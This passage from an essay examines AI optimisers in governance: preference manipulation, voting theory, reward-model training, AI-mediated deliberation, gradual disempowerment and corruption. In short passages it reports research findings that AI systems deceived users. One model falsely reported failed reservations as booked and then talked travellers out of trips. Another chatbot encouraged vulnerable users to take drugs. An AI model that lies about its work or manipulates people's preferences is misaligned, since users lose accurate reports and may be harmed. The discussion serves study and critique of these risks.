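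The process test is the most useful of the three, because a manipulator cannot pass it merely by succeeding. It works better alongside a question about motive: would there still be a reason to change the preference if satisfying it cost nothing? A health service would have a reason to discourage smoking even if cigarettes were free. But if the bus cost nothing to run, running it would score 12 and the campaign only 10, so the system would have no reason to campaign. The question identifies changes whose only purpose is to save the optimiser money, but it misses a zealot, who would convert people even if satisfying their preferences cost nothing.

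### Taking away the reason to persuade

Some researchers try to design objectives that give a system no incentive to change people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives the example of a robot that can take a long path or a short one with a person standing on it. An ordinary optimiser pushes him into the river and takes the short path. The alternative objective treats his position as "delicate" and scores every action as though he were still on the path. Pushing him therefore doesn't improve the robot's score, and it takes the long path. If he moves on his own, the robot can take the short path.

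Preferences can be delicate in the same sense. The town's system would score its campaign as though the residents still wanted the bus, get −2, and choose the bus instead. This removes the incentive to change preferences, but the system could still change them by accident. For example, if it cancelled the bus for some other reason, people might get used to staying in. The designers also have to estimate what residents would have wanted without the system, which becomes harder the longer it has been running.

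A penalty can also deal with accidental changes to preferences. In the recommender study, Carroll and colleagues retrained the long-range system to score well by users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Its score by initial tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers call this loss of almost 30% slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree. A city would also struggle to find a baseline, since no one can observe how its residents would develop under randomly chosen policies.

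Correcting a model's behaviour without removing the incentive worked less well. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the total, but the harmful advice hardly declined. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about failed reservations. But it still could not make the bookings, so it learned to talk travellers out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

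A simpler safeguard is to divide the work. One body could record what residents want before the system acts, and another could decide whether the city should try to persuade anyone of anything. The system would then control neither the survey nor the campaign. However, it also could not explain trade-offs to residents itself, and the families in Boston needed someone to do that. A negotiated standard of the kind Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour could be less strict. It could let a city's system answer questions about the bus but forbid it to start a conversation in order to reduce demand.

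### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, already bans some manipulation by AI. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and they bind public authorities as well as companies. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

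The therapy chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs would be an obvious target of the law. The law covers a technique's effects as well as its purpose, so it does not require proof that anyone intended the harm. This matters because systems can learn from ratings to manipulate people without anyone planning it.

The campaign for evenings at home would probably be legal. If its claims were true and residents knew who was making them, it would be hard to show that it had impaired anyone's ability to decide. A person who loses interest in taking the bus also suffers no significant harm. The Act protects individuals from being tricked into damaging decisions, so a series of campaigns could cause a city to lose its evening buses, village schools and late opening hours without harming any one person enough to break the law.

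## Whether disagreement is a cost to be reduced

If a city's campaigns worked, its residents would end up wanting the same things and its council meetings would be short. Disagreement takes time and delays decisions, so this may look like a further gain in efficiency. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a public consultation on how the United States should allocate donated kidneys. The consultation produced a formula that doctors and patient groups praised, but it took 20 years.

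### What agreement costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best case for treating disagreement as a cost. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* adds two costs to work out how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. *External costs* are what a person suffers from decisions that others take against her wishes. These costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, since she can then veto whatever would hurt her. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number who must agree, steeply so near unanimity, because any member can then hold out for most of the benefit. A rational person choosing a rule in advance would require agreement from the number of people that makes the sum of the two costs smallest.

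Suppose nine neighbours share a courtyard, and k of them must agree before anyone changes it. Let the external cost be (9 − k)² and the decision cost k², both invented for illustration.

| Number who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if agreeing costs twice as much | Total if agreeing costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 9 | 45 | 54 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 16 | 41 | 57 | 33 |
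| 5 | 16 | 25 | 41 | 66 | 28.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 36 | 45 | 81 | 27 |
| 9 | 0 | 81 | 81 | 162 | 40.5 |

The total is lowest at k = 4.5, so four and five tie. Five is the safer choice, because two separate groups of four could authorise opposite plans. If the cost of reaching agreement doubles, the best number falls to three, and if it halves, the best number rises to six. In general, if that cost is multiplied by c, the best number is 9/(1 + c).

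The model implies that if an AI system speeds up negotiation, the neighbours should require more consent, rather than let officials consult fewer people. When agreement is easier to reach, they can give more protection to whoever might lose the vote. If the system cut the decision cost to an eighth, they should require eight of the nine to agree.

An official can reach the opposite conclusion only by forgetting the external costs. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were the only costs. A program told to shorten the planning process has roughly the objective of minimising decision costs alone.

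According to the same chapter, people who resemble one another bargain less and have less to fear from one another's decisions. If a campaign made the nine neighbours more alike and halved both costs, the best rule would stay at four or five, but the total would fall from 41 to 20.5. Halving the bargaining cost alone would lower it only to 27. An optimiser scored on the total would therefore do better by making people alike than by helping them negotiate, and the formula doesn't count what people lose by becoming alike.

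The model also assumes that a machine can reduce the costs that matter. Buchanan and Tullock thought people spend much of their effort on strategy, such as hiding how much they want a deal to get better terms. Faster drafting does not stop that, but a rule just short of unanimity helps, because a stubborn neighbour gains little by holding out when the others can do without her. *Habermolt* (2026) adds that an AI mediator saves the mediator's time, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on.

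The political scientist Douglas Rae made a more basic objection in 1969. The model's external costs fall to zero when everyone must agree, but people also suffer when a veto blocks something they need. If eight neighbours want a ramp and the ninth refuses, the one who uses a wheelchair is harmed by the delay. Rae argued that someone who expects to favour change as often as she opposes it should choose simple majority rule. Easier agreement is therefore a reason to require more consent mainly where acting can do more harm than waiting, as when a council wants to close its only school.

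### What dissenters contribute

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that everyone loses when a society silences a dissenter. The dissenter may be right, or may hold part of the truth that the prevailing view lacks. Even if she is completely wrong, people who never have to answer her will hold their own opinion as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it.

The kidney consultation illustrates the second possibility. The old formula counted time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Objectors asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored how urgently some patients needed a kidney, and the new formula weighs ten variables. An optimiser that treated those objections as delay would have kept improving the allocation by the old standard, and could not have learned from its score that the standard left something out.

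Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, builds a defence of democracy on this idea in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that how well a group solves problems depends more on how differently its members think than on their individual ability. Since nobody knows which problems will come up, the safest way to get that variety is to include everyone. In the film *Twelve Angry Men*, one of her examples, a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people handle a switchblade, while his better-off colleagues do not. Landemore relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson has criticised as too trivial to support such conclusions. The juror example does not depend on the theorem, but it shows only that diversity can help.

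Other democrats would defend an equal say even for people who contribute nothing useful. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron notes that people often need a common decision while disagreeing about what it should be. A majority vote lets them reach one without pretending that the losers agreed or that their view was foolish. It gives each opinion as much weight as it can have without outweighing anyone else's. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people understand their own lives best and judge other people's interests with a bias towards their own. Each person therefore needs to be able to see that the procedure treats her as an equal. A planner who happened to give everyone a fair share would not meet that need, because residents would have to take the fairness on trust.

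Waldron and Christiano can accept that arguing takes a lot of time and effort, and that a town should not waste people's evenings. But on their view, a town that saves time by taking away some residents' say defeats the purpose of the procedure.

### The case for rule by the informed

Jason Brennan thinks an equal say gives too much power to people who don't know what they are deciding. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares voters with jurors. If a jury convicted a man without listening to the evidence, nobody would think the state was entitled to punish him. Brennan argues that citizens likewise have a right not to live under the decisions of an incompetent electorate. His alternative is *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable.

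One version, which he calls government by simulated oracle, would suit an AI system well. Everyone states their policy preferences, gives demographic details and takes a test of basic political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate what the public would have wanted if everyone had scored full marks, and the government follows that estimate.

A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, helps to clarify where Brennan and Landemore disagree. Suppose nine people vote on a question that has a right answer, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right about 73% of the time if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 27% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Adding voters makes the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. Brennan thinks voters make the same systematic errors, particularly about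 economics, whereas Landemore thinks their errors mostly differ and tend to cancel out. Which of them is right is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the subject.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund imagines telling an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing more gives someone a claim to be heard, but showing that others must obey takes a further argument.

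Critics also point out that wealthier people tend to score better on tests of political knowledge, so a test would shift power towards them. The simulated oracle corrects for this by estimating what poorer citizens would want if they knew more. But the estimate is based on the poorer citizens who score well, and it assumes that they differ from their neighbours only in what they know. The soda-tax researchers needed the same assumption about dietitians. Someone also has to write the test, and Brennan would let a democratic process define competence, which means relying on voters he considers incompetent.

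Someone can value dissent without supporting equal votes. Mill wanted every opinion heard, but he also proposed extra votes for the educated. Brennan's argument is strongest where voters share a goal but misjudge the means, as when they want lower rents but support a policy that will raise them. It is much weaker where people know the facts but rank the outcomes differently, because a test score cannot settle questions such as whose child should get up at five.

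### Three voters and no winner

Condorcet found the first obstacle to avoiding this dispute by building a neutral system that works out what society prefers. Suppose a grant will pay for an evening bus, a library or a pool, and three residents rank them as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bus | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Bus |
| Chloe | Pool | Bus | Library |

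Two of the three people prefer the bus to the library, two prefer the library to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the bus. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's is circular. If the town votes on two options first and then sets the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the clerk who writes the agenda decides the result.

The town could instead award two points for a first place and one for a second. All three options then score 3. Now suppose Ben moves the pool to last place, below the bus. The bus then scores 4 and the library still scores 3. The bus has moved ahead of the library because Ben changed his mind about the pool, even though nobody has changed how they rank the bus against the library.

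Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other rule avoids such trouble entirely. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. He required the group to rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and its ranking of any two options to depend only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet both conditions copy one fixed person's ranking, whatever the others want.

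Planners can sometimes avoid the theorem's conclusion. If the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, as may happen with school starting times, majority voting produces no circle. A planner can also consider how strongly people feel, but must then decide how to compare Ana's strength of feeling with Ben's. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, note that voting systems based on rankings invite strategic voting unless they have some other undesirable property. Towns still manage to choose between buses and libraries. But when a program reports that society prefers the bus, its designers have contributed an agenda, a points system or a scale, and residents can reasonably ask why they chose it.

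### How training averages disagreement away

Developers of language models make such a choice when they train on human feedback, usually without describing it as a voting rule. They show raters pairs of answers and fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score r. The standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

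If 60% of ratings favour A, the fitted gap between the scores is about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards A, or six in ten insist on A and the rest find it offensive. Kazeev and Phan, who reject this method for their own reasons, say that it largely treats disagreement as noise to be averaged away.

The next stage exaggerates the majority's lead. Developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. After ideal training, the odds of A over B are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. Users would then receive A about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

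Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters differ in ways the reward model cannot observe, this kind of training combines their views much as a points system does. It therefore has the same weakness that appeared when Ben went off the pool. Pluralistic alignment methods are meant to preserve the minority's answer, but somebody must still choose when a town can have only one bus timetable.

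### An AI mediator

Some researchers use language models to help people find a position they can share. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree.

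Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election on the predicted rankings and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these themselves, criticised the winning statement and received revised versions. If the predicted rankings form a perfect circle like Ana, Ben and Chloe's, even an election method designed for such cases returns a tie, so the system does not avoid Arrow's problem.

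To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who could earn a generous bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest lead, and it was over trained amateurs rather than professional mediators. The machine's larger advantage was speed, as it wrote statements in seconds while the humans took minutes.

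The discussions also changed opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator. The effect may come from mediation in general, because opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

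The system treated minorities better than a simple majority vote would. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members. Based on an analysis of the text, their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques. But outside judges saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority's view. Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

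In a further trial, 200 people chosen to represent the British population met online for three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused these shifts. But the sessions included no expert testimony and the system did not check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could have agreed on a statement that repeated it.

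### Compromise, persuasion and exclusion

A measure of agreement can rise for very different reasons. Suppose a group of five splits three to two in favour of a hostel, which gives a score of 20 on the measure Tessler and colleagues used.

The group might compromise on a smaller hostel with a night warden, which all five can accept. If a survey then repeats the original question, the score is still 20, because nobody has changed their mind about the original hostel. The score rises to 60 if someone persuades one opponent, and to 100 if both opponents leave the group. An optimiser rewarded for this score would therefore gain most from excluding the opponents and nothing from the compromise.

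The researchers avoided the worst of this problem. They also asked how strongly people endorsed the group statement, which detects compromise, and they measured agreement only in rounds where all five members stayed to the end. A council that used the same measure without these precautions could report rising agreement while its critics stopped attending.

Exclusion can also be unintentional. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. Those people would still take part, but the simulated election would miscount their votes. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

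Larger groups bring other risks. A statement that a thousand people endorse may have very little content, for example that everyone wants a safe and friendly neighbourhood. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in two further stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. But if a hundred people share an unpopular view and one of them sits at each table, the other nine may treat that person as an oddity, and a view held by a tenth of the residents could be lost at the first stage.

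*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper criticism by Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that people can endorse a statement because it fairly records what they still disagree about. That is a good answer if the system will write such statements, but its training rewards endorsement, and people may be less likely to endorse a clear account of their disagreement than a vague agreement.

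AI can also reduce the cost of disagreement without reducing the disagreement itself. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Their positions on policy did not change. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, such a tool would lower decision costs without making people alike, and in that case the neighbours should require more consent.

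### A sharing rule trained on votes

Another team, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), used votes as the objective in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60%.

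If the fund is divided equally, each coin a player puts in returns 1.6 coins to the group but only 0.4 to that player, so people are tempted to keep their coins and share in what the others put in. If the fund pays people in proportion to what they put in, this temptation disappears, but the richest player stays ahead. The researchers trained a program to find a rule that people would vote for, using simulated players that imitated the behaviour of real ones.

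New players tried the program's rule and a rival, then voted. The program's rule won 66% of the votes against equal shares and 61% against shares in proportion to contributions. It won 54.5% against a third rival, which rewarded people for the fraction of their own coins they gave, but had no reliable lead over that rival when starting wealth was most unequal. The program's rule also won 62% against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

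The winning rule rewarded players mostly for the fraction of their coins they gave, so a poor player who gave both of her 2 coins did as well under it as a rich one who gave all 10. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. This combination of equality and strictness does not belong to any one political camp.

The researchers also trained a rule on simulated players who acted only to maximise their own return. When wealth was unequal, that rule paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. Favouring the majority left everyone with less, because the rich player soon stopped contributing coins that the others needed. Real players preferred the original rule by 57% to 43%.

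Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule trained on votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they expressly reject "AI government". Their experiment partly eased this problem by choosing the rule for the final rounds through a lottery weighted by votes. A rule with three of the four votes had a three-quarters chance of applying, so the losing side sometimes got its way. A town couldn't easily use the same method to decide how to run its schools.

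Tacchetti and colleagues describe a follow-up that began with a random rule, collected votes, retrained the rule and repeated the process. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. They warn that players who knew their choices would train the rule could change their behaviour to skew it. They also call this a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership. Without deliberation, players can reject a rule but have no way to argue that the game itself is unfair.

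### Who sets the objective

*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) argues that this last power is the one that matters. An AI system maximises a single measurable objective, but people have different objectives, so almost any system creates winners and losers. Kasy, an economist at Oxford, concludes that the public must control what algorithms maximise, and the data and computers they need, through debate and binding collective decisions at many levels of society.

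The tax policy an AI recommends depends heavily on the objective it is given. The Salesforce tax planner maximised equality multiplied by productivity, an objective no citizen had voted for. It did well by that standard, but Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the resulting tax rates exceeded 50% at every income and reached 80% for some people on lower incomes, which few electorates would accept.

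In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to help a company choose a standard. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and found that the projects shared largely unstated assumptions. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. Kasy's argument suggests a reason to agree, since a company that asks for advice remains free to ignore it.

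The legal philosopher John Danaher worries about what happens after the objective is set. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses *algocracy* to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they bind can take part in them and understand the reasons for them. A system could therefore produce excellent results and still lack legitimacy if nobody could follow how it reached them. Danaher doubts that society can resist such useful systems, or that better tools for understanding them will solve the problem.

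Few citizens understand the tax code either, but a taxpayer can hire an accountant who does, and a court can make the tax office give its reasons. Designers can keep an AI's decisions open to similar scrutiny. Koster and colleagues gave their program no memory of earlier rounds so that anyone could see its whole sharing rule on a simple chart. This limited what the program could learn, but the program still won the votes.

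Some people say they would accept more than Danaher would allow. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. About two-thirds of Spanish respondents were in favour, while 69% of British respondents were opposed. The survey predates today's chatbots, and such answers may express annoyance with politicians more than trust in machines. The question also did not specify what the algorithm would maximise. Behaviour in the experiments is not much more informative. Participants in the mediation study knew that an algorithm had written the statements and endorsed them anyway, but they could still criticise them and vote. Koster and colleagues think their players might have preferred human referees if they had known which referees were human.

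### When a state does not need its citizens' work

The rich player in the investment game got a fair deal partly because the others needed his coins. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar protects ordinary people in modern states. Governments and companies respond to people because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments and companies need their labour. Wages make up about 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending about 70%. A government that ruined its citizens' lives would lose its workers, its tax revenue and eventually its power.

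If AI systems took over most of that work, this second protection would weaken. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have little financial reason to make sure its citizens were represented, and strikes would do it little harm. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to restore the balance. All this could happen simply because firms and ministries replace people where machines do the job better, since those that refuse will fall behind. It doesn't require any machine to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become permanent and might even lead to extinction.

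In Buchanan and Tullock's sum, the external costs fall on the people who lose a decision, and rulers feel those costs only if the losers can do something about them. If they can neither withdraw their work nor vote anyone out, a government can ignore them and still record a saving in decision costs.

The argument has weak points. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway funds a good part of its public spending from oil wealth and remains a democracy. Citizens could also own shares in AI companies or receive a guaranteed income, which would let them keep much of their power as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this last point that people might grow richer while making fewer and fewer of the decisions.

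Norway is also less reassuring than it looks, because it was already a democracy when it found oil. Its institutions decided how to use the wealth before the wealth could reshape them, whereas several states that found oil under autocratic rule have stayed autocratic. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and who therefore have a reason to protect pensions. These examples suggest that voting can protect people whose work the state does not need, if they win the vote first and can still enforce it. They do not show whether voting would protect a whole population in that position, since no state has yet been funded mainly by AI. The extinction claim is much more speculative than the claim about incentives, because it requires every later attempt at correction to fail.

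## Whether corruption can be handed to an optimiser

Some people might not want an optimiser to minimise corruption, even though it has fewer defenders than dissent or parents' wish for a late school bell. Hardly anyone defends a planner who takes a contractor's money to keep fifty unneeded buses on the road. But some social scientists have argued that bribes can help a badly governed country to grow, and many who disagree accept that stopping every bribe would cost more than it saved. People also disagree about which acts are corrupt, so somebody has to define corruption before a program can minimise it.

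### Bribes that get round bad rules

In *Economic Development through Bureaucratic Corruption* (1964), the economist Nathaniel Leff argued that bribery can protect people from a bad policy. In the early 1960s, Chile and Brazil tried to hold down food prices. Food production stagnated in Chile, where officials enforced the controls faithfully, but rose in Brazil, where corrupt officials let them fail. Leff also thought that bribery could work like an auction. If officials sell scarce import licences to whoever pays most, the licences will tend to go to efficient firms, which can make the most profit from them. The political scientist Samuel Huntington similarly argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that honesty can make a rigid, over-centralised bureaucracy even worse for economic growth.

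This argument takes the bad rules as given, but the economist Gunnar Myrdal objected that officials who can take bribes to bypass delays have a reason to create them. Daniel Kaufmann and Shang-Jin Wei later found that firms that paid more bribes spent more time dealing with officials, which fits Myrdal's suspicion. The auction may also favour the wrong firm, since a builder who plans to skimp on cement can afford a bigger bribe than one who doesn't.

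Paolo Mauro's *Corruption and Growth* (1995) tested the argument using ratings of corruption, red tape and courts in nearly 70 countries, which a business-information company had collected from its local correspondents in the early 1980s. Countries with worse ratings invested less and grew more slowly. Mauro estimated that if Bangladesh's bureaucracy became as honest and efficient as Uruguay's, investment would rise by almost five percentage points of national income and annual growth by more than half a point. He also found that corruption did similar damage to investment in countries with heavy and light red tape. If bribes mainly helped people to escape bad rules, corruption should have done less harm where there was more red tape.

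Slow growth might itself cause corruption, for instance by keeping officials' pay low. Mauro therefore used a measure of ethnic and linguistic division to predict how corrupt a country would be, and found that higher predicted corruption also went with lower investment. The method assumes that such divisions affect investment only through the quality of institutions, which is doubtful because divided societies may also find it harder to agree on roads and schools.

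Pierre-Guillaume Méon and Khalid Sekkat put Leff's idea to a more direct test in *Does Corruption Grease or Sand the Wheels of Growth?* (2005). They studied between 63 and 71 countries from 1970 to 1998, using equations of roughly this form:

growth = a + b·C + d·(C × G) + other factors

Here C is corruption and G is the quality of governance, so one more unit of corruption changes growth by b + d·G. If bribes compensate for bad government, this number should rise as governance gets worse. Méon and Sekkat found that it fell, so corruption did the most damage in the worst-governed countries.

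Five years later, Méon and Laurent Weill reached a different result by measuring how much countries produced from their labour and capital. In *Is Corruption an Efficient Grease?* (2010), they found that corruption was harmful where institutions worked well but sometimes went with higher efficiency where they worked badly. Most cross-country evidence is against Leff, but the answer depends partly on the measure of success. These studies also rely on ratings of how corrupt a country seems, and people may think worse of a government when its economy is struggling.

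An experiment in Delhi avoids that weakness. In *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues followed 822 people who wanted a licence. They offered some a bonus for getting one quickly, gave others free driving lessons, and gave the rest neither. Both the bonus and the lessons helped people to get licences, but people offered the bonus were more likely to make illegal payments through agents and to get a licence without being able to drive. The payments let applicants avoid the slow office, as Leff would have expected, but also the driving test. An optimiser scored on licences issued per day would still have scored higher.

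### How much corruption a cost-minimiser leaves alone

Even if every bribe does harm, preventing bribes costs money. Daron Acemoglu and Thierry Verdier analysed this trade-off in *The Choice between Market Failures and Corruption* (2000). A government that wants to stop factories polluting needs inspectors, and factories can bribe inspectors. The government can pay inspectors well enough that they fear losing their jobs, but it then spends more on wages and draws people away from other work. The paper shows that preventing all corruption can be too expensive to be worthwhile, so the best available policy may be to keep the inspections and accept that some inspectors will take bribes.

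Suppose corruption costs a city 100 a year. Halving the losses would cost 10, cutting them by 90% would cost 60, and cutting them by 99% would cost 150. (These numbers are invented.)

| Cut in losses | Losses that remain | Cost of enforcement | Total | Total if enforcement costs half as much | Total if enforcement costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
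| 50% | 50 | 10 | 60 | 55 | 51 |
| 90% | 10 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 16 |
| 99% | 1 | 150 | 151 | 76 | 16 |

A program that minimised the total would halve the losses and stop. Going on to 90% would save another 40 but cost another 50.

AI could change this result by making it cheaper to check contracts and bank records. If enforcement cost half as much, the city should cut losses by 90%. At a tenth of the cost, cutting them by 99% would do just as well. But the table includes only what the city pays. An honest engineer may spend a year under suspicion, and her colleagues may stop approving repairs for fear of an inquiry. If nobody adds these harms to the formula, the program will recommend too harsh a campaign when detection is cheap.

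Telling the program to minimise corruption regardless of the consequences would be worse. Every public contract gives somebody a chance to steal, so the surest way to prevent a rigged contract for school meals is to stop providing the meals. Acemoglu and Verdier's inspectors were worth having despite the bribes because they reduced pollution, but an objective based only on bribes would leave out that benefit.

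### A wrong at any level

An official who sells a place in public housing wrongs the family who should have had it, even if the buyer would enjoy the flat more. The table omits this wrong because it treats a bribe like a leaking pipe. In *Political Corruption* (2021), the philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti argue that the wrong lies in how officials use the powers of their office. On their view, officials owe one another an account of how they use those powers, and an official is corrupt if she uses them for a purpose that her mandate can't justify. A bribe can therefore be wrong even if it harms nobody's health or income.

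Even if every bribe is wrong, the city need not spend 150 to stop almost all corruption. An official's duty never to take a bribe does not oblige the city to prevent every bribe at any price. Burglary is also always wrong, but that does not justify stationing a police officer in every home. Someone who sees corruption as a wrong could therefore accept the same enforcement budget as the economist.

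People who see corruption as an inefficiency and people who see it as a wrong would still disagree about what to do when a case is discovered. Suppose an auditor can prove that a clerk took a bribe of 200 to speed up a permit, and a hearing would cost 5,000. A program that minimised costs would drop the case unless the hearing deterred enough other clerks. If corruption is a wrong, the city should answer the complaint of the applicants who waited their turn, even if the hearing costs more than it saves.

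The same distinction applies to an AI system's own conduct. Kazeev and Phan's lawfulness constraint forbids a system to arrange a bribe or fabricate evidence. Reducing other people's corruption, however, is a goal, and an optimiser could pursue it by reading every official's private messages or by punishing people on suspicion. Suspects' rights to know the accusation, to answer it and to be presumed innocent therefore need to be constraints on how the system pursues that goal. These constraints make the system less effective at reducing corruption, since some guilty people will escape. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone accepted this when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

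### Cousins, patients and lobbyists

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, calls his country "a country of cousins", according to El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*. He means that dealing fairly is difficult where everybody knows somebody. If an official gives a contract to her cousin, a program might label it nepotism, while her family might think it disloyal to do anything else. Alena Ledeneva found a similar double standard in *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998), her study of how people in the Soviet Union used contacts to get scarce goods. They tended to call their own exchanges helping friends and describe other people's as something less respectable.

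In Arabic, using connections to get a job or a service is called *wasta*. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International asked about it in its 2019 survey of the Middle East and North Africa. In Jordan, about 4% of people who had used public services said they had paid a bribe, but about a quarter said they had used wasta, as did about half in Lebanon. The organisation's 2021 survey of the European Union found a similar gap in health care, where about 6% of people had paid a bribe and 29% had relied on connections. A program told to minimise bribery would find few offenders in Jordanian offices or European hospitals. If its designers also counted the use of connections as corruption, it would find several times as many, even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

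Unlike these surveys of behaviour, the European Commission's 2013 Eurobarometer survey measured what people considered acceptable. About a quarter of Europeans thought it at least sometimes acceptable to do a favour to get something they wanted from a public service, while about one in six thought it acceptable to give money. Many people evidently judge the same exchange more harshly when it involves cash.

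Some informal help deserves protection. If a nurse tells her neighbour which form to fill in, the neighbour gets treatment sooner and no one loses a place. But if she moves the neighbour up the waiting list, she uses the power of her job and makes another patient wait longer. Survey respondents might describe both as using a connection, and the two might look the same in phone records. A program that penalised both would save very little and make people afraid to help one another.

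Lobbying raises the opposite problem, because it can be legal and still do what a bribe does. Handing a minister cash is a crime, but a company may commit no crime by letting him expect a well-paid directorship after he leaves office. In *What Does Corruption Mean in a Democracy?* (2004), the political theorist Mark Warren argues that corruption in a democracy means secretly excluding people from decisions they have a right to a say in. By that standard, some legal lobbying is corrupt, but it is not corrupt for a charity to openly lobby the council for more buses with wheelchair lifts.

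Patronage is just as hard to define. Most people accept that a new mayor may choose advisers who share her politics, but would object if she gave party workers jobs as bridge inspectors. If designers trained a program on past convictions, it would reproduce the distinctions that lawmakers and prosecutors had drawn. It might flag a poor family's favours more often than a rich company's, because the company can afford lawyers who keep it within the law.

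### Investigators' tools in China

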